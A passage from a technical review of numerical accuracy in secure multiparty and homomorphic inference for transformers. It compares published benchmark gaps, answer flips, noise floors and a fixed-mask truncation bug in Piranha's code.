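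A small loss on every token and a large loss on a few can give the same average. A gap of 0.0019 nats could mean that every correct token's probability fell by 0.19 per cent, or that one in about 5,300 had its probability divided by about 22,000 (a loss of 10 nats) while the others stayed the same. Gains and losses can also cancel. If half of the correct tokens became 10 per cent more likely and the other half 9.1 per cent less likely, perplexity would not change.

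Perplexity is also weak evidence about generated text. The test always feeds the model the article's real preceding tokens, so a wrong token never becomes part of the next input. The score depends only on the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, whichever token it would have chosen.

### Errors that a benchmark does expose

When Dong and colleagues replaced BERT-base's layer normalisation with batch normalisation, its Matthews correlation on CoLA fell from 0.616 to −0.020. Accuracy might have made the same failure look less serious. Suppose the altered network rejected only ten sentences, eight of which were actually acceptable. Its Matthews correlation would be −0.023, but its accuracy would still be 68.6 per cent. A reader who did not know the class sizes could think the network was only moderately worse, when it had lost the ability to do the task.

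Iron, a second case, multiplies layer normalisation's scale factor into the next weight matrix in advance. BOLT reimplemented Iron and found that this shortcut reduces accuracy almost to the level of guessing. In BERT, the output of layer normalisation goes to the next matrix product and also, through the residual connection, to a later addition. Moving the scale factor into the matrix leaves the copy on the residual connection unscaled. Each formula looks correct in isolation, so testing the functions one at a time would not reveal the fault.

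### Converting gaps into answers

Kei and Chow tested SHAFT on the full validation sets of QNLI, CoLA and SST-2 (classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative). They fine-tuned BERT-base for each task, ran the models with 16 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring, and averaged the results over ten runs.

On QNLI, accuracy fell from 90.77 to 90.38 per cent, or about 21 of 5,463 answers. On SST-2, it fell from 92.66 to 92.20 per cent, or 4 of 872 answers. On CoLA, the Matthews correlation fell from 0.5778 to 0.5685, or about 4 answers.

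Comparing such gaps with sampling error helps to judge whether they matter. A test set is a sample of the questions that a network might face, so a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a network with accuracy p on n items. For QNLI it is √(0.908 · 0.092/5,463), or 0.39 percentage points, which equals SHAFT's gap. For SST-2 it is 0.88 points, about twice SHAFT's gap on that task.

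The gaps are therefore no larger than the uncertainty in the ordinary network's accuracy, but this does not show that they arose by chance. Both runs used the same questions, so the uncertainty of the difference depends on how many individual answers changed, which cannot be determined from the two scores.

The table applies the same conversion to SHAFT and two other systems that run BERT-base without replacing its functions with simpler ones. BumbleBee is a two-party system, MOAI is a homomorphic one, and their test sets differ. The sizes of MOAI's test sets come from the counts of matching and non-matching answers that Zhang and colleagues report.

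| System and task | Test items | Plaintext | Secure | Answers lost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAFT, QNLI | 5,463 | 90.77 | 90.38 | 21 | 0.39 |
| SHAFT, SST-2 | 872 | 92.66 | 92.20 | 4 | 0.88 |
| SHAFT, CoLA | 1,043 | 0.5778 | 0.5685 | about 4 | about 0.03 |
| BumbleBee, QNLI | 1,000 | 90.30 | 90.20 | 1 | 0.94 |
| BumbleBee, RTE | 277 | 70.04 | 70.04 | 0 | 2.8 |
| BumbleBee, CoLA | 1,043 | 0.6157 | 0.6082 | about 3 | about 0.03 |
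| MOAI, QNLI | 5,464 | 90.7 | 90.5 | about 11 | 0.39 |
| MOAI, SST-2 | 1,822 | 93.9 | 93.8 | about 2 | 0.56 |
| MOAI, RTE | 3,001 | 65.7 | 65.5 | about 6 | 0.87 |

BumbleBee's results are good evidence for their sample size, because it runs the actual two-party protocol on every item instead of simulating it on plaintext. In BERT-base, it computes GELU and the exponential with only 12 fractional bits. It also reports testing an image classifier on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, where accuracy fell from 73.17 to 72.57 per cent. A single pass over 1,000 pictures can only give multiples of 0.1 per cent, so the set must have been larger or the figures must be averages.

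In addition to reporting MOAI's scores, Zhang and colleagues compared the output of every layer with the plaintext run. The error grew over the first six or seven of BERT's twelve layers and then levelled off. The layer-by-layer comparison is more informative than the three scores because it shows that the error stopped growing before it reached the output.

### Doubts about NEXUS's scores

The reported BERT-base losses for NEXUS, the earlier homomorphic system, are 0.16 points on RTE, 0.25 on SST-2 and 0.40 on QNLI. These look similar to the other systems' results, but there are reasons for caution.

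The RTE scores in NEXUS are 70.04 and 69.88 per cent. A single pass over the 277 items could not produce this gap of 0.16 points, because each answer is worth 0.36. The plaintext SST-2 score of 92.36 per cent is also impossible for a single pass over the 872 validation sentences, where 805 correct answers give 92.32 and 806 give 92.43. BOLT's developers took the same figure from earlier work, where it was an average over several trained networks. If NEXUS's baseline is that average, the comparison is between different networks and does not measure numerical error.

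If Zhang and colleagues are right that NEXUS's parts can't run in sequence as published, its accuracy scores probably come from a simulation or from a version of the code that includes the missing steps.

### Two precision settings in one system

Cheng and colleagues tested Mosformer, their three-server system, in two settings. The first uses a 64-bit ring with 16 fractional bits throughout. The second switches to smaller rings for the non-linear functions, with 12 fractional bits for softmax and the inverse square root and 6 for GELU, so GELU's smallest step is 1/64. In STS-B, a model rates how similar two sentences are, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and human ratings, times 100.

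| Task | Plaintext | 64-bit ring throughout | Smaller rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (accuracy) | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.1 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 69.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 |
| STS-B (correlation) | 86.1 | 85.3 | 87.0 |
| WikiText-103, GPT-2 Base (perplexity) | 37.5 | 37.6 | 38.4 |

In tests on a basic transformer, the smaller rings reduced running time by about 30 per cent and traffic by 25 per cent. They also increased the accuracy loss on QNLI from 0.4 to 1.5 points. A 1.5-point loss would be about 82 answers on the full validation set and is almost four times the standard error. The perplexity gap rose from about 0.003 to 0.024 nats, nearly thirteen times PUMA's largest gap. Because the network, the data and the protocol family stayed the same, this is one of the clearest measurements of how lower precision affects a secure transformer.

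Cheng and colleagues state the losses as relative percentages, so a fall from 90.6 to 89.1 counts as a 1.7 per cent loss. They also list a 1.0 per cent "drop" on STS-B with the smaller rings, although the score rose from 86.1 to 87.0. They attribute the rise to luck, since small errors can improve the ranking of the sentence pairs.

### Almost every gap is a loss

Sampling error can explain any one of these small gaps, but not why the secure run usually scored lower. PUMA, SHAFT, BumbleBee, NEXUS, MOAI and Mosformer's more precise setting provide 28 comparisons of accuracy or correlation without retraining. The secure run scored lower in 23 of them, equal in 4 and higher in 1. Without NEXUS, the counts are 17, 4 and 1.

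Secure inference with these systems probably causes a small loss of accuracy, typically a few tenths of a point. Of the 24 comparisons where the scores differed, 23 were losses. If numerical errors only changed borderline answers at random, gains should be nearly as common as losses, because a network is right about half the time on items where it is undecided. A result this lopsided would then be as unlikely as 23 tails in 24 coin tosses. The comparisons are not independent, since most use BERT-base and several share a test set, so the real odds are less extreme. Consistent bias in some of the approximations may contribute to the loss. For example, PUMA's softmax always gives too much weight to the top token.

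### Retrained networks

BOLT fine-tunes BERT to tolerate low precision, and can also discard half the words in a text to save time. Its developers compared it with the average of several plaintext networks from earlier work. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences have the same meaning. Its metric is F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and ignores correctly rejected pairs.

| Task | Plaintext networks, mean ± standard deviation | BOLT, all words | BOLT, half the words |
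|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (F1) | 90.00 ± 0.23 | 90.53 | 89.95 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 69.70 ± 1.50 | 69.68 | 69.31 |
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 92.36 ± 0.59 | 91.74 | 92.78 |
| STS-B (correlation) | 89.62 ± 0.31 | 87.97 | 88.44 |

The standard deviations show how much an ordinary BERT's score varies from one training run to the next. On RTE, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between secure and baseline scores in the literature. Only the STS-B result clearly falls outside the variation between runs. BOLT's developers give the maximum loss as 1.3 per cent, which is the relative loss on STS-B with half the words, but the loss is 1.8 per cent with all the words.

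Oddly, BOLT scored a point higher on SST-2 after discarding half of the text. Its developers attribute this to errors in converting between two moduli, which occur with probability |x|/2^37, the same formula as for wrap errors under local truncation. A network that keeps all the words performs more conversions and so makes more of these errors. But the difference is only about nine sentences, and the two versions were fine-tuned differently, so chance could also explain it.

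Zhu and colleagues compared EncFormer, which replaces softmax, layer normalisation and GELU with simpler functions, with a standard BERT and with a "teacher", a plaintext BERT that uses the replacement functions. On RTE, the standard BERT scored 72.56 per cent, the teacher 69.43 and the encrypted network 70.03. Encryption therefore seems to lose seven correct answers out of 277 when the baseline is the standard BERT, and to add about two when it is the teacher.

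On SST-2, the encrypted network scored 0.35 points below the teacher and 0.65 below the standard network. On MRPC, the gaps in accuracy were 0.25 and 0.99 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the encrypted computation itself does little harm and that most of the loss comes from the replacement functions. Using two baselines supports this conclusion better than using one would, though the 0.25-point gap on MRPC is a difference of one answer out of 408. Zhu and colleagues also distilled the parameters of the replacement functions for encrypted inference, so the comparison with the teacher may not completely isolate numerical error.

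### Models with billions of parameters

*From Models to Services* (2026), a review of methods for checking hosted models, notes that most evaluations of cryptographic inference stop at the scale of BERT, whose base version has 110 million parameters. PUMA was the first system to run a model with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-7B, and BumbleBee later ran the same model with two parties.

There is less evidence of accuracy for larger models. For LLaMA-7B, Dong and colleagues report that PUMA generates exactly the same tokens as the plaintext model, and give one example. A single example can reveal a gross error, but could miss a difference in one token out of a hundred. A larger test would be slow. At 200 seconds per token, generating one token for each of 1,000 eight-token prompts would take 56 hours, and most benchmark questions are longer than eight tokens.

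NEXUS reports that Llama-3-8B's scores fell from 82.75 to 81.24 per cent on RTE, from 94.94 to 94.46 on SST-2 and from 90.70 to 90.20 on QNLI. The RTE gap would be about four answers out of 277. The doubts about NEXUS's BERT scores apply here too. The timing test for Llama-3-8B also used inputs of 8 tokens, too short for a pair of texts from RTE, so the accuracy and speed figures must describe different runs. Zhang and colleagues have since extended MOAI to Llama-3-8B.

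Simulation avoids the delay of running the encrypted protocol. TruncFormer's results on programming problems, for example, come from fixed-point arithmetic on unencrypted data. They cover long outputs from a model with 7 billion parameters but exclude any effects that only the real protocol would cause.

### What makes a comparison weak or strong

Two papers can report the same gap on the strength of very different tests. The table lists the choices that matter most.

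| Design choice | Weak comparison | Strong comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | a small subset | the full set, with its size |
| Secure run | approximated functions on plaintext | the real protocol with fresh random masks |
| Baseline | a retrained or quantised network, or a score from another paper | the original network on the same items |
| Precision | unstated, or different in the speed test | ring size, fractional bits and truncation method, the same in all tests |
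| Model | a small one from several years ago | one of the size that people now use |
| Task | two well-separated classes | free text, or many close alternatives |
| Input length | 8 to 128 tokens | as long as in the intended use |

Papers that test on subsets usually do so to save time. BumbleBee takes 2.55 minutes for one BERT-base input on a fast local network, so the full QNLI validation set would take almost ten days, while the 1,000 questions in the test took less than two. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it requires four times as many. A subset is also less likely to include a rare failure. If one inference in 2,000 goes badly wrong, a test with 1,000 items has a 61 per cent chance of missing it, compared with 7 per cent for the full QNLI set.

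A simulation can use the full set, but it reproduces only the errors programmed into it. The recommendation of 26 fractional bits for local truncation was misleading because it came from test code without random masks. In the real protocol, the masks differ each time, so a single run may be lucky or unlucky. An average over ten runs, such as SHAFT's, does not show how much the runs differed unless the spread is also reported.

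Secure scores from different papers can't be used to rank the systems because their baselines differ too much. For BERT-base on CoLA, the plaintext score is 0.616 in PUMA's test and 0.5778 in SHAFT's because the networks were fine-tuned differently. SHAFT's encrypted score of 0.5685 is therefore lower than PUMA's 0.613 mostly because of the baseline, not encryption. Perplexities vary even more. The plaintext GPT-2 Base scores 16.284 in PUMA's paper and 37.5 in Mosformer's, and Cheng and colleagues list PUMA's baseline as 12.3. Perplexity depends on details such as how the testers cut the articles into passages, so only the gap between plaintext and encrypted scores within one paper is meaningful.

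PUMA and BumbleBee come closest to a fair comparison. Their baselines for BERT-base agree to three digits on both CoLA and RTE, so they probably used the same published network. PUMA lost about one correct answer on CoLA and BumbleBee about three, too small a difference to call either more accurate.

A quantised baseline narrows the gap in the same way as a retrained one. If the plaintext network already uses 8-bit weights, for example, both scores include any loss from quantisation, so the comparison doesn't show it. The remaining gap is a useful measure of how faithfully the protocol reproduces the quantised network, but it doesn't measure the loss relative to the network the developers originally tested.

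Precision settings matter because they trade accuracy against speed. Mosformer is faster with small rings and more accurate with the 64-bit ring, so combining its best speed with its best accuracy would describe a result that neither setting achieves. Papers can also misstate the settings of other systems. NEXUS compares its precision with that of BOLT and BumbleBee by assuming that both use a 32-bit ring with 12 fractional bits, but BOLT uses 37 bits, and BumbleBee uses 64 bits with 18 fractional bits except in some non-linear functions.

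A small numerical error is more likely to change an answer on a harder task. A two-class network makes one choice per input, and fine-tuning tends to push its two scores far apart, whereas a language model writing 500 tokens makes 500 choices among tens of thousands of candidates. If numerical error changed one choice in 1,000, about five of the 5,463 answers on QNLI would change, far fewer than the standard error of 21 answers. In generated text, as calculated earlier, the same rate would make about 39 per cent of 500-token answers diverge from the baseline.

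Input length affects the numerical error. The GLUE tests of these systems use inputs of at most 128 tokens, so they cannot expose errors that matter only in long contexts, such as the rounding of many tiny softmax exponentials to zero.

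## Whether individual answers change

A hospital wants the same reading of a patient's X-ray that the ordinary network would have given. Matching benchmark scores do not guarantee this, because two runs can both get 90 per cent of the items right but make mistakes on different ones. A flip is an item on which the secure run and the plaintext baseline give different answers. A short proof rules out flips on some items. For the rest, researchers can estimate the number of flips, or run both versions and count them.

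### When an answer cannot change

A classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit, the score before softmax. If every logit is off by less than half the gap between the top two, the answer cannot change.

Suppose every secure logit lies within ε of the plaintext one. Let a be the top plaintext class and b any other class. At worst, the secure run lowers a's logit by ε and raises b's by ε, which shrinks the gap between them by 2ε. If 2ε is smaller than the gap between the top two plaintext logits, a still has the highest logit in the secure run.

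The same ε limits the change in every token's log-probability to 2ε. The log-probability of token i is

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σ exp(zⱼ)

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If secure inference changes each logit by at most ε, the first term changes by at most ε. Each exponential is multiplied by a factor between e^−ε and e^ε, so the sum changes by a factor in the same range and its logarithm by at most ε. The log-probability therefore changes by at most 2ε, and so does the logarithm of perplexity, which is the negative average of log-probabilities. PUMA's largest gap in log-perplexity was 0.0019 nats, so at least one logit must have been off by 0.00095 or more. The gap gives no maximum for the logit error, because increases and decreases in log-probability can cancel in the average.

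It is hard to find an ε that holds for every input, because the worst-case bounds for transformers are far too large to use. Developers therefore measure logit errors on test items. *PRICE* (2026), a paper on a homomorphic image classifier, reports a largest relative logit error of 0.00032 over five data sets and concludes that this is too small to change any top answer. If the leading logits are around 10, the absolute error is 0.0032, and the top answer could change only for images whose top two logits differ by less than 0.0064. This is much better evidence that answers stay the same than the paper's identical accuracy scores, but it covers only the tested images.

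Lauter and Volkova (2020), in *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis*, start from the network's confidence instead of the gap between logits. If the top class has a probability of 0.6, no other class can have more than 0.4. By their calculation, each probability can then be off by about 9 per cent of its value (a relative error of 0.0909) without changing the top class. They also show that softmax turns an absolute error in the logits into a relative error in the probabilities that is at most 5.5 times as large. Dividing 0.0909 by 5.5 gives a tolerance of about 0.0165 per logit.

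Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to logits that are ln 1.5, or 0.405, apart, so errors below 0.2 in each logit cannot change the answer. This direct argument allows errors about twelve times larger than Lauter and Volkova's limit of 0.0165, because they bound each probability separately. Even 0.0165 is over 4,000 times the smallest step at 18 fractional bits. But Lauter and Volkova's guarantee requires at least 60 per cent confidence on every possible input, which they assume without proof. Language models often give their top token a probability below one half, and the confidence argument then guarantees nothing.

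### How many flips to expect

Sakr, Patil and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning*, define the mismatch probability as the chance that a fixed-point classifier and its floating-point original disagree on a random input. They bound this probability for a linear classifier, which answers yes or no depending on whether w·x + b is positive.

Rounding the weights and inputs adds noise to w·x + b. The answer can change only if the noise is larger than m, the distance of w·x + b from zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, noise with variance v exceeds m in size with probability at most v/m². Only noise towards zero can change the sign, which halves the bound to v/(2m²). If v is 0.0001 and m is 0.1, the chance of a mismatch is at most 0.5 per cent. Averaging v/(2m²) over all inputs gives a bound on the overall mismatch probability. Adding one fractional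 bit to both weights and inputs divides this bound by four.

A low mismatch probability also limits the loss of accuracy. If the original is right 92 per cent of the time and the two versions disagree on 1 per cent of inputs, the fixed-point version is right at least 91 per cent of the time. But two versions with similar accuracy can still disagree on many inputs.

In 2017 Sakr and co-workers extended the bound to deep networks. The extended bound depends on the gaps between the top score and every other score, and on how strongly each rounded weight and activation affects those gaps.

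The method's weakness is that it relies on the average of 1/m². If inputs can fall arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, as they usually can, the true average is infinite. An estimate from a test set is always finite, but it depends mostly on the few items nearest the boundary.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) uses a noise model instead of the worst-case inequality. It studies reward models, which score answers so that they can be ranked, before and after compression to fewer bits. It assumes that compression adds normally distributed noise to the gap between two answers' scores. If the gap is z times the noise's standard deviation, the probability that the ranking flips is 50 per cent at z = 0, 16 per cent at z = 1 and 2.3 per cent at z = 2. Across 30 combinations of model and compression method, between 88.9 and 100 per cent of flips had z below 2.

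Small truncation errors in a secure run should likewise flip only near-ties. A flip on an item with a wide gap between the top answers would suggest a different fault, such as a wrap error or an input outside the range where a polynomial approximation is accurate.

### Equal scores, different answers

Counting flips in language models comes from research on compression. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared 16-bit models with versions compressed by six methods. On seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Their counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise them by 20 to 40 per cent on multiple-choice tasks.

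Although a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one, nearly as many answers improve as get worse, because models are less sure of their wrong answers. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options, the average probability gap between the top two options was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 wrong ones. If 21 of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only 0.9 percentage points, although 83 answers had changed.

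In an August 2026 audit, *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original for which item-by-item results were available. In 145 of them, the two models had identical accuracy, yet a median of 7.2 per cent of items changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

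These studies concern compressed models, whose weights often have only 4 or 8 bits. A fixed-point format with 16 or 18 fractional bits is much more precise, so secure runs that keep the original functions probably change far fewer answers. Newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones in the same way, though.

Few papers on secure inference report how many answers flip. Most give one score for secure inference and one for the baseline, and the difference between them is only the minimum number of flips. For example, SHAFT gets about 21 fewer QNLI answers right on average, so at least that many flip in an average run, but the number could be several hundred. Some studies compare too few items to count flips. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) tests its unencrypted classifier on 22,604 DNA sequences, but its strongest encrypted result is one complete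 run on one input.

### A net loss of 21 answers

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the items that one run got right and the other got wrong. If the secure run and the baseline were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be the correct one on such an item. The test calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these items did.

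The table applies it to two ways of reaching a net loss of 21 correct answers on QNLI's 5,463 items. QNLI has two classes, so every changed answer is either a loss or a gain.

| Answers lost | Answers gained | Items that flipped | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 0.4% | about 1 in a million |
| 200 | 179 | 6.9% | about 30% |

In the upper row, the secure run is almost certainly less accurate than the baseline, though it changes few answers. In the lower row, the loss of accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the run changes 18 times as many answers. McNemar's test detects whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other, not how many answers change in total. For Singh's extreme case, with 34 changes in each direction, it gives a probability of 100 per cent, although a third of the answers changed.

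Actual results can look like the lower row. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested compressed versions of two models that choose one option from a fixed list. Over 31,275 questions, an 8-bit version of the larger, 27-billion-parameter model lost 126 correct answers and gained 104. A 4-bit version lost 436, gained 430, and swapped 134 wrong answers for other wrong ones, so 1,000 answers changed while accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points.

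A test that finds no significant difference does not show that two models are equivalent, because a small test rarely finds anything. To support a claim of equivalence, developers must state in advance the largest difference in accuracy they would accept, m, and test whether the true difference is smaller. Singh gives the number of items this takes, for an 80 per cent chance of success when the two models are in fact equally accurate:

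n = (2.49·√d / m)²

Here d is the share of items that flip between right and wrong. With m at half a percentage point, the test needs about 1,000 items for a system that flips 0.4 per cent of them, and about 17,000 for one that flips 6.9 per cent. QNLI is large enough only for the first. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh examined stated a margin in advance.

### Total variation distance

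If a secure run flips one answer in 1,000, a test of 300 items will probably show no flips. For small tests, the total variation distance between the secure and baseline output probabilities is more informative because every item contributes to it. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If the baseline gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and the secure run gives 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, the differences add up to 0.06 and the distance is 0.03.

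An answer can change only if the total variation distance is at least half the gap between the top two probabilities, here 0.10. For another option to become the most probable, the drop in the top option's probability plus the rise in the other's must at least equal that gap, and neither change can exceed the total variation distance.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that the share of tokens whose top choice changed was close to the average total variation across 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 language models. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95 per cent of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. The proved limit allows several times more flips, so the ratio near one is an empirical regularity. It would be expected if compression disturbed the logits roughly like random noise.

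If the ratio also held for secure inference, it could be used to estimate the number of flips from a logit error. When no logit is off by more than 0.01, the total variation is at most 0.005, so about one token in 200 would flip at worst. But the ratio depends on the type of error. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested it on a smaller model that chooses among named options. The median ratio was 0.92 for rounded weights, but total variation did not track flips when they deleted layers. On questions unlike the model's training data, the median ratio over all their changes was 1.75. Truncation errors resemble rounding errors, but the errors from replacing GELU with a quadratic, or from using a softmax that always favours the top token, may not.

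Felicio recommends counting flips directly whenever both models can run on the task. Many papers instead report KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. When errors are small, KL divergence grows with the square of the error. A few tokens can dominate its average, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different numbers of flips on different texts.

### The noise floor

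Some answers would flip even without cryptography. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast kernels, the low-level routines that run on a graphics card, this order depends on the shape of the data. A request can therefore get slightly different logits depending on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. The number of flips between two plaintext runs of the same model is the noise floor for comparisons with encrypted runs.

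Blagojevich and Sunderland measured whether individual answers change, using 2,400 decisions. They varied one factor at a time, including the engine (the program that serves the model). The table gives the number of decisions that flipped, and its last two rows show the effect of compression within one engine.

| Change | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the engine llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
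| Restart of the engine vLLM, 16-bit model | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit model | 20 | 22 |
| Different engine | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batches of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The floor ranges from 0 to 0.92 per cent, and one repeat is not enough to measure it. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger 4-bit model a third time, the three pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 decisions. All their runs used one type of machine, and other set-ups can be noisier. In *Flide* (2026), up to 3.2 per cent of a vLLM server's top answers changed when it served 64 simultaneous clients instead of one.

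Smaller models in 32-bit arithmetic change their answers much less often. Khan and Tiwari's model, with 421 million parameters, changed none of 2,294 decisions when they varied the batch size or the order of the items. Switching this model to bfloat16 changed 0.2 per cent of decisions on data like its training set and 2.2 per cent on public benchmark questions. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports that moving a classifier between a GPU and a CPU shifted the logits by at most 0.000003 for BERT and 0.0018 for GPT-2. No label changed in 128 comparisons for each model type.

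Developers can also remove the noise. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), plaintext runs are identical to the last bit if the type of graphics card, the software, the kernels, the number format and the division of work among cards all stay the same. Even then, adding other requests to the batch generally changed the output. Kernels that always add in the same order prevent this change too, but *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 63 per cent slowdown in matrix multiplication with them.

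### What agreement to demand

The appropriate standard for judging changed answers depends on the baseline. With exact truncation, if any answer differs between the secure run and its plaintext simulation, the code has a fault.

Most secure systems for transformers are tested on BERT-sized classifiers, whose answers almost never change between 32-bit plaintext runs on different hardware. Nearly every flip therefore comes from the secure computation. The systems' designers can reasonably be asked to list the flipped items with the gap between the top two logits for each, and to show that all of them were near-ties.

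Perfect agreement is an unrealistic standard for large language models in 16-bit arithmetic. Changing the engine, batch size or kernel flipped 0.25 to 0.67 per cent of Blagojevich and Sunderland's decisions, and providers routinely make such changes. A secure run with a similar flip rate on the same items disturbs users about as much as a software update does. The comparison should also include repeated secure runs, since protocols with random truncation vary from run to run. A low flip rate is still not sufficient, because the flips on near-tied items could hide a few wrap errors on confidently answered ones.

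A bfloat16 baseline can also be less accurate than the secure run. The format rounds logits to steps of 0.0625 to 0.25, so the top two tokens can tie exactly. Felicio found such ties at a median of 1.16 per cent of positions. A secure run with 18 fractional bits would usually separate the tied tokens and might choose a different one from the baseline about half the time. It would then disagree with the baseline on about 0.6 per cent of tokens, even with no numerical error of its own. Computing the baseline in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this problem.

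### Generated text

When a model generates text greedily, always picking the token with the highest logit, a position-by-position comparison of the encrypted and floating-point outputs measures numerical error only up to the first token that differs. After that, the two runs are continuing different texts.

The chance that two texts match completely falls quickly with length. The table assumes that flips occur independently at a fixed rate.

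| Flips per token | 20 tokens match | 500 tokens match | 5,000 tokens match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 95% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 0.7% | almost never |

Dong and colleagues tested PUMA on LLaMA-7B with the prompt "Q: What is the largest animal?" and fixed randomness. The secure and plaintext versions both answered that it was the blue whale, then generated a question about the smallest animal and answered that it was the bee. The shared mistake counts slightly in PUMA's favour, because it suggests that the secure run reproduces this particular model and does not merely reach the correct answer. But the match, which covers more than 20 tokens, is weak evidence of a low flip rate. Even if 14 per cent of tokens flipped, 20 in a row would match about once in 20 attempts. Much of this text is also highly predictable, so the gaps between the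 top tokens were probably wide.

Two plaintext runs can also produce different outputs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with greedy selection and different batch sizes. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the output first differed from the prompt's solo run at token 58. Batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as the solo run. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also found that greedy outputs diverged across 12 combinations of graphics cards and batch sizes, though much less with 32-bit arithmetic. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite an experiment by Chen in which two kernels each reproduced their own output exactly but never matched each other's text.

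A better test feeds both versions the same text, as perplexity tests do, and compares their top choices for the next token at each position. This method, called teacher forcing, gives a flip rate per token. It also saves time, because a transformer scores the next token at every position in a single pass. In PUMA's timings for LLaMA-7B, each additional input token added about 20 seconds, while the second generated token took 164 seconds. A secure run over a 100-token passage would give 100 comparisons in perhaps an eighth of the time needed to generate 100 tokens, although the time per input token may rise for longer texts.

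Teacher forcing does not show whether a different token would lead to a paraphrase or to a different conclusion, and tasks vary in how often the conclusion changes. For two versions of one compression method tested by Dutta and colleagues, 12 to 30 per cent of answers flipped between right and wrong on GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems, compared with 2 to 4 per cent on TriviaQA, which asks short factual questions. A system meant for long reasoning therefore also needs to be tested on complete generated answers, with a second plaintext run of the same problems to show how many conclusions change without encryption.

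## Testing implementations against plaintext runs

Error bounds and security proofs describe a protocol on paper, and its implementation can differ. Researchers often simplify steps that do not seem to affect the result, and the compilers that turn a model into secure operations can contain faults. Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Testing of MPC Compilers* that logic bugs in these compilers can quietly produce wrong outputs. Developers look for such problems by running the secure code and the plaintext baseline on the same inputs. The comparison is informative only if the tested code does the same arithmetic as a real deployment.

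### A fixed mask in released code

Piranha, a platform that runs secure inference on graphics cards, passed the comparison with plaintext runs because its code left out the randomness in truncation. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists five platforms that truncate with random errors: EdaBits, ABY2.0, CrypTen, Bicoptor and Piranha's version of Falcon. The published accuracy tests cover Piranha's versions for two, three and four servers. All three truncate with shared random pairs, as ABY3 does, but reveal x + r instead of x − r, where r is a random mask. Piranha's developers recommended 26 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring.

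Zhou and colleagues found that the code always used the same mask, 2^26. When the divisor is 16, the equivalent mask is 16. For x = 75, the servers reveal 91, shift it right by four bits to get 5, and subtract 1, which gives the correct quotient, 4. Adding 16 does not change the lowest four bits, so nothing carries out of them, and the mask is too small to push the sum out of the ring. The code therefore truncated exactly, without the errors of the protocol it was supposed to run. It also provided no privacy at this step, because a server that sees 91 and knows the mask can work out 75.

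The recommended setting fails when the masks are truly random. A number with 5 integer bits and 26 fractional bits takes up 31 bits, and a product of two such numbers takes up 62, almost filling a 64-bit ring. The bound on the probability of a wrap error is then one half. Smaller products fail less often, but at the rate given earlier for products of size 1, a network with 50,000 such activations would have about 12 wrap errors per image, each shifting the decoded value by 4,096.

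The table gives the accuracy of the two-server version in per cent. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and Tiny ImageNet has 200, so random guessing scores 10 and 0.5 per cent respectively.

| Network and data | Fixed mask | Random mask | Random mask, factors truncated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 69.63 | 12.74 | 69.62 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 88.31 | 10.60 | 88.29 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 26.39 | 0.45 | 26.35 |
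| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 54.89 | 0.43 | 54.92 |

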